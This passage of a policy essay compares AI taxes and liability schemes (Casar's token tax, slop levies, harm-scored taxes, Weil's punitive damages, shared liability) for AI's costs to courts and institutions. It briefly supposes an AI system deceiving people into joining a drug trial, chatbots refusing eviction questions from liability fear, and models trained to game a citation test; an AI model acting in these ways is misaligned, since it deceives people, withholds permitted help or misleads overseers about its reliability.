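Suppose a developer has $10 billion a year in AI revenue, and its tokens are also worth $10 billion at market prices. It would owe the larger of $200 million on the tokens and $300 million on the revenue. The token amount is larger only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, which could happen to a company that gives much of its service away. If the developer also gave free users $10 billion worth of tokens, it would owe $400 million, provided that free tokens count. It isn't certain that they would. PRIA's summary refers to tokens processed, which would seem to include free ones, but the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) refers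 to tokens that companies sell.

The tax applies to companies that develop large models, sell access to them or modify them, with exemptions for some research and non-profit uses. A business that runs a downloadable model itself owes the tax only if it uses the model to cut workforce costs.

All the money would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration, which would give grants for jobs in areas such as childcare, housing and infrastructure. Schools and colleges could apply. The American Federation of Teachers, whose training academy Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic help to fund, supports the bill. But a grant has to create jobs, so a school district couldn't use one to pay for the hours its teachers have already spent investigating essays. A county might be able to hire a court clerk if court work fell within one of the 17 areas the bill covers, but it would have to compete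 with applicants for housing, childcare and other projects.

Casar wrote in an op-ed that an AI tax would aim to slow job losses and fund a jobs programme. The rate is tied to unemployment, which fits those aims and no others. It would stay at its minimum if chatbots filled the courts with worthless lawsuits while unemployment stayed at 4%, but would rise if a recession unrelated to AI pushed unemployment to 8%.

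The official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), shows that the House sent the bill to two committees, and PRIA lists no votes on it. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January 2027 unless it passes within weeks. A later Congress might find a tax easier to pass than most other AI laws because, as Faivre and Cen point out, the budget reconciliation procedure lets tax bills pass with a simple majority. Most other bills need a larger majority to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. A majority that wanted chatbots to check their citations might therefore find it easier to tax chatbots that don't than to require the checks.

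### Who counts the tokens

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, also worry about jobs. Governments get much of their revenue from taxes on wages, and that revenue would shrink if AI did the work instead. They propose adding a percentage tax to the price of tokens, so a 10% tax on $1 of tokens would send 10 cents to the government. The country where the user lives would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies would get some revenue too.

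Most of the paper is about enforcement. Only the developer knows for certain how many tokens its model used, because software can split the same sentence into tokens in several ways and a model may reason at length in tokens that the customer never sees. A dishonest developer could report a high number to its customers and a low one to the tax office.

Irwin and colleagues would have cloud companies do the checking, since most models run on their computers. A cloud company would first compare the developer's figures with its own logs. If that didn't settle the matter, it would charge a "norm" rate based on average token use for that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the developer's systems. They acknowledge that the first two stages don't work reliably yet, so for now every serious check would need an audit, which developers are likely to resist because it exposes their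 trade secrets.

The norm rate would also let a developer whose models use twice the average number of tokens halve its tax by failing the first check. Sweden avoided this problem by setting its default for boilers without measurements at well over twice the average emissions. But much of this system may be unnecessary if the tax is a percentage of the price. The tax office could then audit invoices, as it does for a sales tax, and would need a token count mainly for free use.

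The tax would apply only to final consumers, not to businesses that use AI to make something else. Brookings' *The future of tax policy*, by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, recommends the same, because a tax on business purchases adds to costs at each stage of production. In TaxProf Blog's example, someone who uses ChatGPT to write a love letter would pay the tax, but someone who uses it for an advertising campaign wouldn't.

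Exempting businesses from the tax makes sense for raising revenue, but it has an odd result if the tax is meant to cover institutional costs. A tenant who uses a chatbot to draft an answer to an eviction notice would pay the tax, and the landlord's law firm would not, although the judge has to read filings from both. If the aim is to charge for the judge's time, businesses should pay too.

### One cent per million tokens

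An invented case shows what happens when a tax on all tokens has to pay for a harm that very few of them cause. Suppose a worthless court filing takes 100,000 tokens to draft and costs the court $1,000. Then

harm = $1,000 / 0.1 million tokens = $10,000 per million tokens.

Now suppose that one token in a million goes into such a filing and the rest do no harm. The average harm is

$10,000 / 1,000,000 = $0.01 per million tokens.

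If developers sold 1,000 trillion tokens a year, and people used some of them to draft 10,000 worthless filings that cost the courts $10 million, a tax of one cent per million tokens would raise exactly enough to cover that cost. But the person who drafts one of those filings would pay a tenth of a cent in tax, which is too little to deter anyone.

To make that person pay the full $1,000, the tax would have to be $10,000 per million tokens. A tax office that can't tell a filing from a recipe would have to charge everyone that rate, adding $10 to the price of a 1,000-token recipe. If all users respond to prices to the same degree, the best uniform rate is the average harm, one cent. If people in a lawsuit care less about token prices than other users do, the best rate is even lower, because the tax would mostly discourage harmless use.

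Taxing only legal drafting products would allow a higher rate. If half of those products' tokens went into worthless filings, the average harm would be $5,000 per million tokens, and a 100,000-token draft would carry a tax of $500. That would deter people from using the product, and they would draft with a general chatbot instead. They might then lose a citation check that the specialised product offered.

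If tokens sell for $10 per million, the bill's 2% tax comes to 20 cents per million, or 20 times the one cent that the courts need in this example. So a modest tax could pay for the courts' extra work if Congress gave them the money, which this bill doesn't do. The margin would be smaller if worthless filings accounted for more than one token in a million, or if schools, journals and software projects also received a share.

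### Taxes on slop

Some proposals are about the quality of AI output. In *The Slop Tax, a Brief Introduction*, Pepi proposes that AI companies worth more than about $1 billion pay roughly 1% of their market value every year into a public trust for artists and cultural institutions. He objects to slop, or low-effort AI content, partly because it damages people's trust in what they read and see.

Despite its name, this tax would be based on a company's value, not on how much slop its models produce. A company worth $500 billion would owe about $5 billion a year whether its model produced mostly junk or only corrected people's spelling. Pepi estimates the revenue at $200 billion a year, which implies that the taxed companies are worth $20 trillion. That presumably includes the full value of firms like Google and Microsoft, which do many things besides generating text. Because the amount owed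 wouldn't depend on sales, shareholders would probably bear most of it, as they would with a fixed debt. The money would go to people who make art, so courts and curl's maintainers would get none of it.

Pepi would also tax the revenue of platforms that do nothing to stop slop from spreading, which would reward those that act. A music service might avoid this part of the tax by labelling AI tracks, as Deezer already does.

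*Taxing the Slop* suggests a levy on the volume of output instead, possibly at a rate that rises with volume. This avoids the question of which songs or essays count as slop, and who should decide. Suppose a music generator had to charge $1 for every track after a user's first 20 in a month. Someone who made 5,000 tracks to collect royalties with bots would pay $4,980, and a band making a few demos would pay nothing. The bot owner could avoid the charge by spreading the tracks over 250 accounts, so the generator would have to check identities.

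Volume is a better measure of harm for songs than for text. A bug report about a function that doesn't exist may be only a page long, while a novelist can generate 100,000 words of AI drafts that nobody else has to read.

### A higher tax rate for false answers

In *Can Tax Policy Help Us Control Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Reuven Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor at the University of Michigan, proposes something much closer to a tax on the harm. He would treat an AI program as a taxpayer separate from the company that owns it. Public indices would score each program on harms such as how often it makes things up, and a worse score would mean a higher income tax rate. As with the sugar levy, the owner could lower the tax by improving the product.

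The law would make companies fully liable for everything a program did unless they put it in its own corporate shell. He expects every AI company to choose the shell, as companies with asbestos businesses did, because a shell limits what the owner can lose.

Suppose a chatbot makes a profit of $1 billion a year, and the tax rate is 20% with a good score and 30% with a bad one. Improving the score would save $100 million a year. But if the chatbot makes a loss, it owes nothing at either rate. According to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. An income tax on their chatbots would therefore have no effect on how often they invent court decisions, at least for now. Even a profitable developer could have the parent company charge the shell a large licence fee, leaving little profit there to tax. A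 company would owe a charge per invented citation, like the one in the section on drinks taxes, whether or not it made a profit.

The shell could also harm people who want to sue. If Nippon Life won its case against a shell company that owned only ChatGPT, it might not be able to collect from the rest of OpenAI. ChatGPT is valuable enough to cover Nippon's claim, but a shell might not be able to pay if it faced thousands of claims or owned a less successful chatbot.

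Avi-Yonah compares his indices to the ratings that investors use for companies' environmental and social conduct. Those ratings are an unreliable model because rating firms often disagree widely about the same company. If a score were worth $100 million, lawyers and developers would argue over every point. In *Taxation of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence*, Avi-Yonah, Salama and colleagues (2025) call for an "objective assessment", and counting made-up court decisions is more objective than most other measures of harm.

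TaxProf Blog (2026) reviews an article by Harpaz, a legal scholar who thinks treating AI systems as taxpayers is impractical in the near term. Lawmakers would have to decide which systems qualify and write new rules for them. Harpaz also objects that people would ultimately bear the tax. Avi-Yonah accepts this, which is also true of taxes on companies. He wants the owners of an AI program to feel the tax because they are the ones who can improve the program.

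### Thirty-four options

Ramzanali, who works at a policy centre at Vanderbilt University, supports the idea behind Casar's bill. His October 2026 paper lists 34 taxes, without recommending any one of them, and sorts them by what they tax: data centres, chips, data, AI companies and their products, automation, and income or wealth in general. Casar's bill combines two of them, the AI revenue tax and the token tax. Avi-Yonah's plan belongs under AI personhood. Pepi's levy on market value resembles a wealth tax on companies but has no exact match in the list.

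None of the 34 headings mentions courts, schools or the cost of checking AI output. Most of those that put a price on a specific cost to other people, such as an emissions tax and a water fee, concern data centres. This seems to reflect lawmakers' concerns. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in them. Senator Ron Wyden wants a tax on data centres' receipts and would prioritise helping people who lose out as AI changes the economy.

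According to ITEP, a tax research institute, Congress could use its taxing power to spread AI's gains more fairly, deal with AI's specific harms or acquire a public stake in AI companies. Most of the federal proposals have the first or third aim. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, complain that the debate has turned to which tax to choose before lawmakers have said what they want to achieve and how a tax can help achieve it.

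### Subscribers, businesses and free users

How much of an AI tax reaches customers depends on how easily buyers and sellers can adjust. It also depends on how AI companies charge, which differs between customers.

A 3% tax on a $20 monthly subscription is 60 cents. If every large developer owed the tax at once, subscribers would probably pay most of it. But under a flat subscription, they would pay the same amount whether they drafted one complaint that month or fifty. Even a much higher token tax might not change how much they write, unless developers tightened usage limits in response.

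Businesses often pay by the token, so they would notice the tax on every task. Some might also pay it twice. Suppose a developer sells $40 worth of tokens to a small company, which uses them in a legal drafting product that it sells for $100. If both owe 3% of their revenue, the total is $4.20. A developer that sold the same product directly would owe only $3. The tax would therefore favour large developers over the small companies that build on their models. Some of these small companies are well placed to check citations before a user files anything.

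A developer can't pass the tax on to free users by raising prices. It could absorb the tax, show more advertisements or offer less for free. Offering less seems likely if free tokens count towards the tax, since each one would cost the developer slightly more and still earn it nothing directly. People who can't afford a lawyer probably rely on free chatbots more than most, so the tax might leave them with worse service.

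### Models beyond the tax

A person who runs a downloaded model at home would pay nothing under Casar's bill, because the open-weight rule covers only businesses that use such models to cut workforce costs. That rule would be hard to enforce. If a law firm starts using an open model and doesn't replace two paralegals who leave, it may be using the model to cut workforce costs, or it may simply have less work. Irwin and colleagues call self-hosted models a core problem for their own tax. They suggest an international register of advanced chips and hardware that can report how its owner uses it, which is a lot of surveillance to collect a small surcharge.

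Buyers could also avoid a token tax by using foreign models. The newsletter The AI Daily Brief reports critics' objection that a tax on American providers amounts to a subsidy for foreign ones. A government can reduce this problem by taxing sales to its own residents wherever the seller is, as Irwin and colleagues and Avi-Yonah recommend. Many countries already tax digital services this way, though such taxes are easier to enforce against a large company with local customers than against an obscure website.

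Few people would switch to avoid a 3% tax, because prices for similar models already differ by more than that. A company that spends $50 million a year on AI might switch, since it would save $1.5 million. A tax high enough to deter bad filings would lead nearly everyone to switch, including the people who draft those filings.

When users switch to untaxed models, the institutions' costs stay the same, because a court has to read a filing whether an American or a Chinese model drafted it. If 20% of use moved to untaxed models, a tax that had exactly covered the courts' costs would cover only 80% of them. Raising the rate by a quarter would make up the difference, but it would also give more people a reason to switch.

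Smaller countries also face a political obstacle. When European governments taxed the revenue of digital companies, many of them American, the United States threatened tariffs. Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries acting together, such as the EU, could resist such pressure better than a single country.

### The case for taxing AI less

Many economists would rather not tax AI itself. According to Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, the Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that taxing the profits from AI would capture its economic gains without making American companies less competitive. In another article, the Tax Foundation calls Sanders' plans to tax automation "punitive".

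The economist Brian Albrecht makes a stronger version of the argument in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*. He argues that data centres are capital, so a tax on computing power discourages the investments that make AI cheaper for everyone. He compares it to taxing ladders to protect people who climb coconut trees with their bare hands. He thinks it would be better to let ladders get cheap and tax the coconuts if society wants to redistribute.

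Many economists dislike the idea of taxing computing power because of an old argument in tax theory that the best long-run tax on capital is zero. Suppose an investment earns 5% a year, and a tax takes a fifth of that and leaves 4%. After 30 years the investor has 25% less than without the tax, and after 60 years 44% less. A modest tax on each year's return thus becomes a heavy tax on anything people build for the distant future. The argument depends on assumptions that other economists dispute.

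The best tax rate could even be negative, meaning a subsidy. In the first section's example, a monopoly sold 40,000 court filings when the best number was 50,000. Paying the company $20 per filing would lower its price from $60 to $50 and raise its sales to 50,000. It is strange to subsidize something that burdens the courts, but the arithmetic is correct. The example probably doesn't describe the AI market, where several companies compete and prices have fallen fast.

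These arguments are strongest against taxes meant to raise revenue. A charge for a cost that AI imposes on others is different, because without it the price of AI is too low. But a token tax charges for all use of AI, whether or not that use imposes a cost on anyone else. A critic quoted by The AI Daily Brief wrote "Imagine a bit tax in 1995", and the comparison is fair, because a tax on every bit sent over the internet would have cost a family sharing photographs far more than a spammer sending short messages.

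The newsletter also reports the objection that token prices have fallen so fast that a fixed tax per token would soon exceed the price. A tax of $1 per million tokens is 10% of a $10 price and 1,000% of a 10-cent price. This is a good reason for Casar to use percentages, since he wants revenue. It matters less for a charge based on harm. If token prices fell, a percentage tax would raise less per filing, but each filing would still cost the court the same amount in judges' time.

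Casar replies to the economists that corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI, whereas a tax on AI grows as companies use more of it. Ramzanali's point about unprofitable developers also supports him, because a profits tax would currently raise nothing from three of the main ones. Some people in the industry agree, including Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, who has said his company would be willing to pay a 10% token tax. But Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon, writing for Brookings, expect a specific AI tax to do "far less than its supporters hope". They think it would slow the adoption of AI without raising enough to fix the government's finances, and would rather change how the United States taxes capital in general. That is a reasonable criticism of a tax meant to replace lost wage taxes, but paying for the extra work in courts would take much less money.

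### Where there is a meter

Electricity is the only cost of AI that governments have started to charge for, and it is much easier to measure than a judge's time. According to Faivre and Cen, an Ohio utility told households to expect a $27 increase in their bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. A utility has to build power lines and other equipment before a data centre opens. If the data centre then uses less power than it asked for, other customers may have to cover the difference.

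Ohio's regulator now requires large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they have contracted for, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Suppose a data centre reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40. If it paid only for what it used, other customers would have to cover the cost of the remaining 60. Under the Ohio rule it pays for 85, which leaves them with 15. The rule discourages companies from reserving power they may never need, but it gives them little reason to save electricity, since a data centre that cut its use from 80 megawatts to 60 would still pay for 85.

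Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. In Congress, Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed taxing data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity one cent per kilowatt-hour. A data centre drawing 100 megawatts all year would pay about $8.8 million. Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year for purposes such as affordable housing and cleaning up hazardous waste.

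Even a tax on metered electricity can fail to reflect the harm, because a data centre that runs on wind power would pay the same rate as one that runs on coal. In *Revisiting the Missed Pigouvian Opportunity of the First Industrial Revolution*, Jiang (2026) proposes a carbon-based tax on AI, which would charge the coal-powered centre more. Jiang chooses carbon because it is one of the easiest of AI's external costs to measure. It is also hard to separate the electricity a data centre uses for AI from what it uses for other work, such as running a search engine. That hardly matters for a tax meant to cover the strain on the grid, because a megawatt costs the utility the same whatever the computers are doing.

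An electricity tax would do as little for the courts as a token tax. If drafting the 100,000-token filing used a tenth of a kilowatt-hour, Salinas' tax on it would be a tenth of a cent, the same as the token tax in the earlier example.

The Ohio rule might be worth copying for software projects, which also need capacity before the work arrives. A volunteer project can't hire a maintainer on the chance that an AI company will send it reports and pay for each one. Suppose Anthropic wanted to send a project 100 security reports in a year, and each took six hours to check at $80 an hour, the guess used for curl. The project could ask Anthropic to pay for at least 85 of them in advance, or $40,800, whether or not it sent that many. The project could then hire somebody part-time before the first report came in.

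## The cases compared: measurement, who ends up paying, and safety incentives

The nine cases differ in what anyone can measure, in who pays, and in which of a developer's decisions a charge would change.

| Case | What people measure, or could | Who pays first | Who pays in the end | Developer decision a charge would change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-drafted court filings | Filings and invented citations, but not how many people would have sued anyway | Courts and the other side | Taxpayers, and people who wait longer for a hearing | Whether to check citations, if the charge is per invented citation |
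| Nippon Life v. OpenAI | One company's legal fees | Nippon, or OpenAI if it loses | The loser's owners and perhaps its customers | How ChatGPT answers users about their own lawsuits |
| Schools and universities | Software contracts, exam costs, staff hours if anyone logs them | Schools and universities | Taxpayers, students who pay fees, pupils who learn less | Whether a product for pupils gives hints or answers |
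| Software projects and journals | Submissions received and hours spent on them | Maintainers and reviewers, many of them unpaid | The same people, and users who wait for fixes | How much to check a report before sending it |
| Packaging fees | Weight, material and councils' costs | Producers | Mostly shoppers | Product design, if safer products pay less |
| Marking duties | Whether output carries a readable mark | Developers for the marks, institutions for the checking | Probably customers and taxpayers | Whether to mark output |
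| Drinks taxes and Sweden's charge | Litres, grams of sugar, kilograms of nitrogen oxides | Manufacturers, distributors and plant operators | Shoppers, partly or almost fully; in Sweden, mainly the dirtier plants | How often a model invents facts, if that is the tax base |
| Tobacco, social media and climate claims | Average health costs, staff time, past emissions | Companies | Customers if payments follow sales, shareholders if the sum is fixed | Little, unless a settlement requires product changes |
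| Token tax and similar proposals | Tokens, revenue, company value, electricity | Large AI companies | Probably subscribers and business customers for most of it | How much free use to offer |

### What anyone can measure

Most quantities that are easy to count are poor measures of harm. A developer can count the tokens it sells, but nobody knows how many lawsuits people would have filed without a chatbot. The exceptions are faults that a test can find in the product, such as sugar in a drink. The nearest AI equivalent is a court decision that a chatbot has invented.

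The right fee may also keep changing. *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (2026) treats AI content as a kind of pollution and derives the best tax on each piece. That tax depends on how saturated the market is and how hard it is to find good work there, so a flat fee will usually be too high or too low.

Somebody also has to collect the data. Insurers lack figures on how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* therefore recommends that NIST, the US standards agency, build a database of AI incidents like the one for aviation safety. If courts and schools reported their staff hours to such a database, they wouldn't have to reconstruct those hours years later for a lawsuit.

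### Who ends up paying

Customers bear most of a charge that rises with sales, while shareholders bear a fixed debt for past conduct. If there is no charge, the burden falls on taxpayers and volunteers.

Developers can also use contracts to pass costs to other companies. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that wants strict liability for the most advanced models, complains that the developers of those models use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies. If so, a smaller company could still end up paying under a law that charges the developer.

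As with packaging fees, developers that pass a charge on to customers still have a reason to improve their products, as long as the charge depends on the products' faults. Suppose every developer passes on 85% of the industry's average charge. If one developer cuts its own charge by $1 million, the market price hardly changes because its rivals' costs stay the same, so that developer keeps most of the $1 million.

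### Which charge rewards which decision

A safety incentive is a financial reason for a developer to reduce the harm its product does, rather than to sell less of it. Most of the instruments in the table provide this incentive for only some decisions.

A charge for each invented citation, based on secret tests, would directly reward a developer whose model invents fewer of them. Damages would also reward that developer, but only for inventions that somebody traces and sues over. A token tax would penalise a developer whose model looks up its citations, because lookups use more tokens. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) nevertheless calls such a tax promising because it discourages wasteful use of AI.

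A legal duty is a better way than a charge to get developers to mark AI-generated text, because a developer may lose customers if it marks its text and its competitors don't. OpenAI's survey of ChatGPT users provides evidence on this risk.

Liability is the best instrument for influencing what chatbots refuse to do, because a court can examine what a chatbot told a particular person. It could reward OpenAI for training ChatGPT to accept a lawyer's correct advice instead of encouraging a hopeless motion. It could also lead to too many refusals. Suppose a developer earns 2 cents in advertising each time its free chatbot answers a tenant's question about an eviction notice, but expects to pay an average of 5 cents in damages per answer. The developer would rather have the chatbot refuse, even if the answer is worth $200 to the tenant.

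Charging developers by volume encourages them to limit usage. Such limits make more sense for mass-uploaded songs than for text, because the length of a text is a poor guide to the harm it does.

A modulated fee, with a lower rate for products that teach, suits the design of products for students. Developers already make such products, including study modes. A lower fee might lead them to turn those modes on by default for children, but this is an inference from how drinks makers and boiler operators responded to charges.

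The incentive also has to reach the company that can act on it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to one AI model to competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. When the AI gives bad advice, the agencies lose reputation or pay penalties. The agencies and the developer can both pay for extra training that makes such errors rarer, and each agency bargains with the developer over the price of access.

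In this model the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each wants an advantage over the others. The developer may spend too little. Suppose extra training would save ten agencies $1 million each, and bargaining lets the developer collect half of that through higher fees. The developer would earn $5 million from the training, so it wouldn't pay $7 million for it, even though the developer and the agencies together would be $3 million better off if it did. The results are similar when Tsoy makes the developer, rather than the agencies, liable for the errors, presumably because the access fees adjust.

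In Tsoy's model, larger fines for errors increase spending on safety, and so does a strict enough minimum standard. Both also reduce profits, and a very strict standard could drive the developer out of the market. But the agencies in the model care about errors because errors cost them money. A company that sells AI-drafted complaints may lose no customers when a judge wastes an hour on one, so it has no reason to consider that hour unless somebody charges it for the time.

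### Why testing and approval fall short

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) examines which rules would lead a developer to release only AI that does more good than harm. In the model, a single developer decides how novel to make its product. More novelty makes the product more useful but also widens the range of harm it might do to everybody, including people who don't use it. The developer can sell to the whole population at once or first try the product on a few users. A trial delays most sales but reveals the harm.

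The developer suffers from the harm like everyone else, but it ignores what others suffer. Suppose the product is worth a total of $1 million to 99 households, and the developer, as a monopolist, can charge them that full amount. It will sell the product as long as its own share of the harm is below $1 million. If the harm falls equally on the developer and the 99 households, the total could reach $100 million before the developer stopped selling, even though the product does more harm than good once the total passes $1 million.

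A regulator could order a trial and approve only products whose benefits exceed their harm. That would prevent the worst releases, but the developer would still aim for too much novelty. Suppose there is no uncertainty and the developer can choose between two designs that cost the same to develop. The cautious one brings $1 million in benefits and does $200,000 of harm, while the bold one brings $1.1 million and does $900,000 of harm. Both would get approval, though society gains $800,000 from the cautious design and only $200,000 from the bold one. The developer collects all the benefits and suffers 1% of the harm, so it builds the bold design, which makes it $1,091,000 instead of $998,000.

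Requiring a developer to run a trial, without also requiring approval or imposing liability, does even less. The developer would find out how harmful its product is and could still sell it.

If a developer has to pay for all the harm its product does to others, its interests match society's. It chooses the cautious design even if no regulator has to approve it, and it runs a trial whenever a trial is worth the delay. But this works only if the developer can pay, so Guerreiro and colleagues also consider one whose payments can't exceed its revenue. Suppose a product that earns $1 million has a one-in-ten chance of doing $50 million of damage and otherwise does none. The expected damage is $5 million, but the developer expects to pay only $100,000 because its payment is capped at $1 million, so it releases the product to everybody without a trial.

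With both liability and a compulsory trial, the developer knows how harmful the product is before selling it widely, and withdraws it if liability would take all the revenue. Guerreiro and colleagues find that this combination comes close to the best possible outcome. Its main drawback is that it delays products that were safe enough to release at once.

The result depends on a trial with a few users revealing exactly how much harm the product will do to everybody. A trial could plausibly do this for invented citations, which a developer can count in a sample, but this is much less plausible for extra lawsuits, because a trial with a thousand users can't show what happens to a court's waiting times when millions have the same tool. Guerreiro and colleagues themselves call measuring such harm an arduous task. Their model also leaves out competitors, who might take the market while one developer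 waits for its results.

American law is some way from this combination. According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo thinks courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if judges see AI as socially useful. Plaintiffs would then have to prove that a company was careless in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its product. Calo expects that even liability for carelessness could push companies to test their products better, as it has in computer security.

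### When the harm is more than a company can pay

The cap on what a developer can pay is an old problem in the economics of law. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analysed people and firms that are "judgment proof", meaning they can't pay the full damages a court would award. Somebody with $30,000 will treat an accident that costs others $100,000 like one that costs others $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

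Suppose this person has a 10% chance of causing the $100,000 accident, and a $2,500 precaution would cut that to 5%. The precaution prevents $5,000 of expected harm, so it is worth taking. Under strict liability, it saves the person only 5% of $30,000, or $1,500, so they don't take it. Under a negligence rule that requires the precaution, taking it removes their liability. That saves them 10% of $30,000, or $3,000, which is more than the precaution costs. Shavell shows that negligence can therefore work better than strict liability, though it also fails once the person's assets are low enough.

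Insurance could fill the gap, but people with few assets have little reason to buy it. If the person in the example bought full cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses they would not otherwise bear. Insurance may also make customers less careful if the insurer can't see how careful they are. Shavell (2005) later examined whether the law should require minimum assets or insurance. The basic result has exceptions, and *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* notes that under some conditions people who can't pay take too much care instead of too little.

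For everyday costs, this problem concerns users and small companies more than large developers. OpenAI could easily pay Nippon's $300,000, while Nippon says its opponent in the original lawsuit presents herself as poor. If developers shift liability to small companies by contract, those companies may be unable to pay, and part of the safety incentive would be lost.

Every developer is judgment proof in a catastrophe, meaning it could not pay for all the damage. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in damage. An AI developer whose model helped somebody release a deadly virus would be in the same position on a larger scale.

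### Charging for the disaster that nearly happened

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil, a law professor, proposes treating the development of the most advanced AI like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, so that the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. A court that looks only for negligence would ask whether the developer ran the usual safety tests, but not whether it should have released the model at all, just as it asks whether a driver was speeding but not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people.

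Strict liability alone doesn't help with harm so large that nobody could pay for it, so Weil would add punitive damages in cases where the harm could have been much worse. Suppose an AI system running a risky drug trial can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it tricks people into joining. Patients who get ill can sue for their injuries. But a system that deceives people might have done something far worse, so the court would also make the developer pay punitive damages for having taken that risk.

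Weil gives a formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. The punitive damages in one plaintiff's case are

S = N × (C<sub>P</sub> / C<sub>T</sub>) × (E<sub>P</sub> / E<sub>A</sub>).

N is the expected harm for which no court could collect compensation. C<sub>P</sub> is the plaintiff's own loss, and C<sub>T</sub> is the total of all losses that the developer could realistically pay for. E<sub>P</sub> measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if precautions that halve the risk of that injury also halve the risk of catastrophe. E<sub>A</sub> is the average of this measure over all the injuries.

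Suppose N is $1 billion, and the plaintiff lost $2 million out of a total of $20 million. If the injury is typical, the punitive damages are a tenth of N, or $100 million. If precautions against the injury reduce the catastrophic risk only a fifth as much as average, the punitive damages are $20 million. If those precautions don't reduce the risk at all, which may well be true of precautions against invented court decisions, the punitive damages are zero.

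The damages could be enormous. In Weil's example, a developer whose system had a one-in-a-million chance of causing human extinction would owe a millionth of the value of humanity, which is $80 billion if each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million. Juries would have to estimate such small probabilities from expert testimony, and an estimate ten times too high would make the damages ten times too high. Weil hopes safety researchers can make the estimates more credible by testing what models can do and what they tend to do.

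The method also needs enough near misses. With 1,000 for every real catastrophe, courts could charge for harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, but with only ten, the charges would fall far short of the harm in the worst cases. Weil accepts that liability does little to fund safety research that benefits all developers, or to prevent harm with a long and complicated chain of causes.

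His framework now includes insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a talk announcement (Harvard College, 2026). Whether insurers would make developers safer is disputed. The Institute for Law & AI reports that Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff expect insurers to set premiums in ways that give firms little reason to reduce AI risks, though the institute's own article presents a more hopeful view.

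### Making the other developers pay the rest

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that a company that caused a catastrophe should pay what it could, and that all its rivals should cover the remainder in proportion to how risky they were. If the damage came to $500 billion and the responsible company could pay $200 billion, a rival that accounted for 20% of the rivals' total risk would owe $60 billion. American states already have a similar arrangement for insurers, whose guaranty associations cover claims when a member fails.

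Each company would then have a reason to watch the others, and might share a tool that keeps AI systems under control, because a competitor's accident could cost it billions. Friedman also thinks companies can judge each other's work better and faster than regulators can.

One worry is that a company will take more risks if others share the bill. Friedman's simplest answer is that the others pay nothing until the responsible company has run out of money. He adds that today, when a company can't pay, the cost falls on its victims, who can't supervise the company.

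The formula for riskiness looks like the weak point. Friedman suggests basing it on things like computing power, model size and revenue from AI, which measure how big a developer is, much as tokens do. A company that doubled its spending on safety would owe the same share as before, unless the formula also included test results. Some disasters would also cost more than the whole industry could pay. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

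### Whether everyday charges would reduce severe risks

These proposals are about catastrophes, and none of them would do much to cover the cost of court clerks' extra work. Making developers pay for clerks' and teachers' time might also make a catastrophe less likely, but the arguments for and against this are inferences from economic theory and other industries, not findings about how AI developers behave.

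Charging developers for faults might improve safety because the government would have to learn how to measure those faults. It would need to hire people who can test models, keep the test questions secret and check what developers report. Faivre and Cen point out that many proposed AI rules depend on audits and evaluations that are still immature, and that governments struggle to compete with companies for experts. Staff who had spent five years catching developers that trained their models to pass a citation test would be useful for more serious tests. Their skills would only partly carry over, though, because checking citations requires someone who knows law, while finding out whether a model could help make a biological weapon requires a biologist.

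Better reliability on one task might also carry over to others, depending on how the developer achieves it. If the developer trains its model to flag uncertainty, the model may also report more honestly when it works unsupervised on other tasks. If the developer connects the model to a database of court decisions, only the citations improve. A charge per invented citation rewards both methods equally, and the database is probably cheaper.

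A charge would also set a precedent, because once developers file a yearly return on one kind of fault, adding another takes less political effort. Sweden widened its nitrogen oxide charge after introducing it, and Britain is about to do the same with its drinks levy. But both extensions cover more of the same thing. A legislature could not extend a charge to catastrophes in this way, because there is no yearly count of them.

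### What happens to the work nobody measures

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give the best reason to expect the opposite effect. They begin with a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drill pupils on what the tests cover and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests miss.

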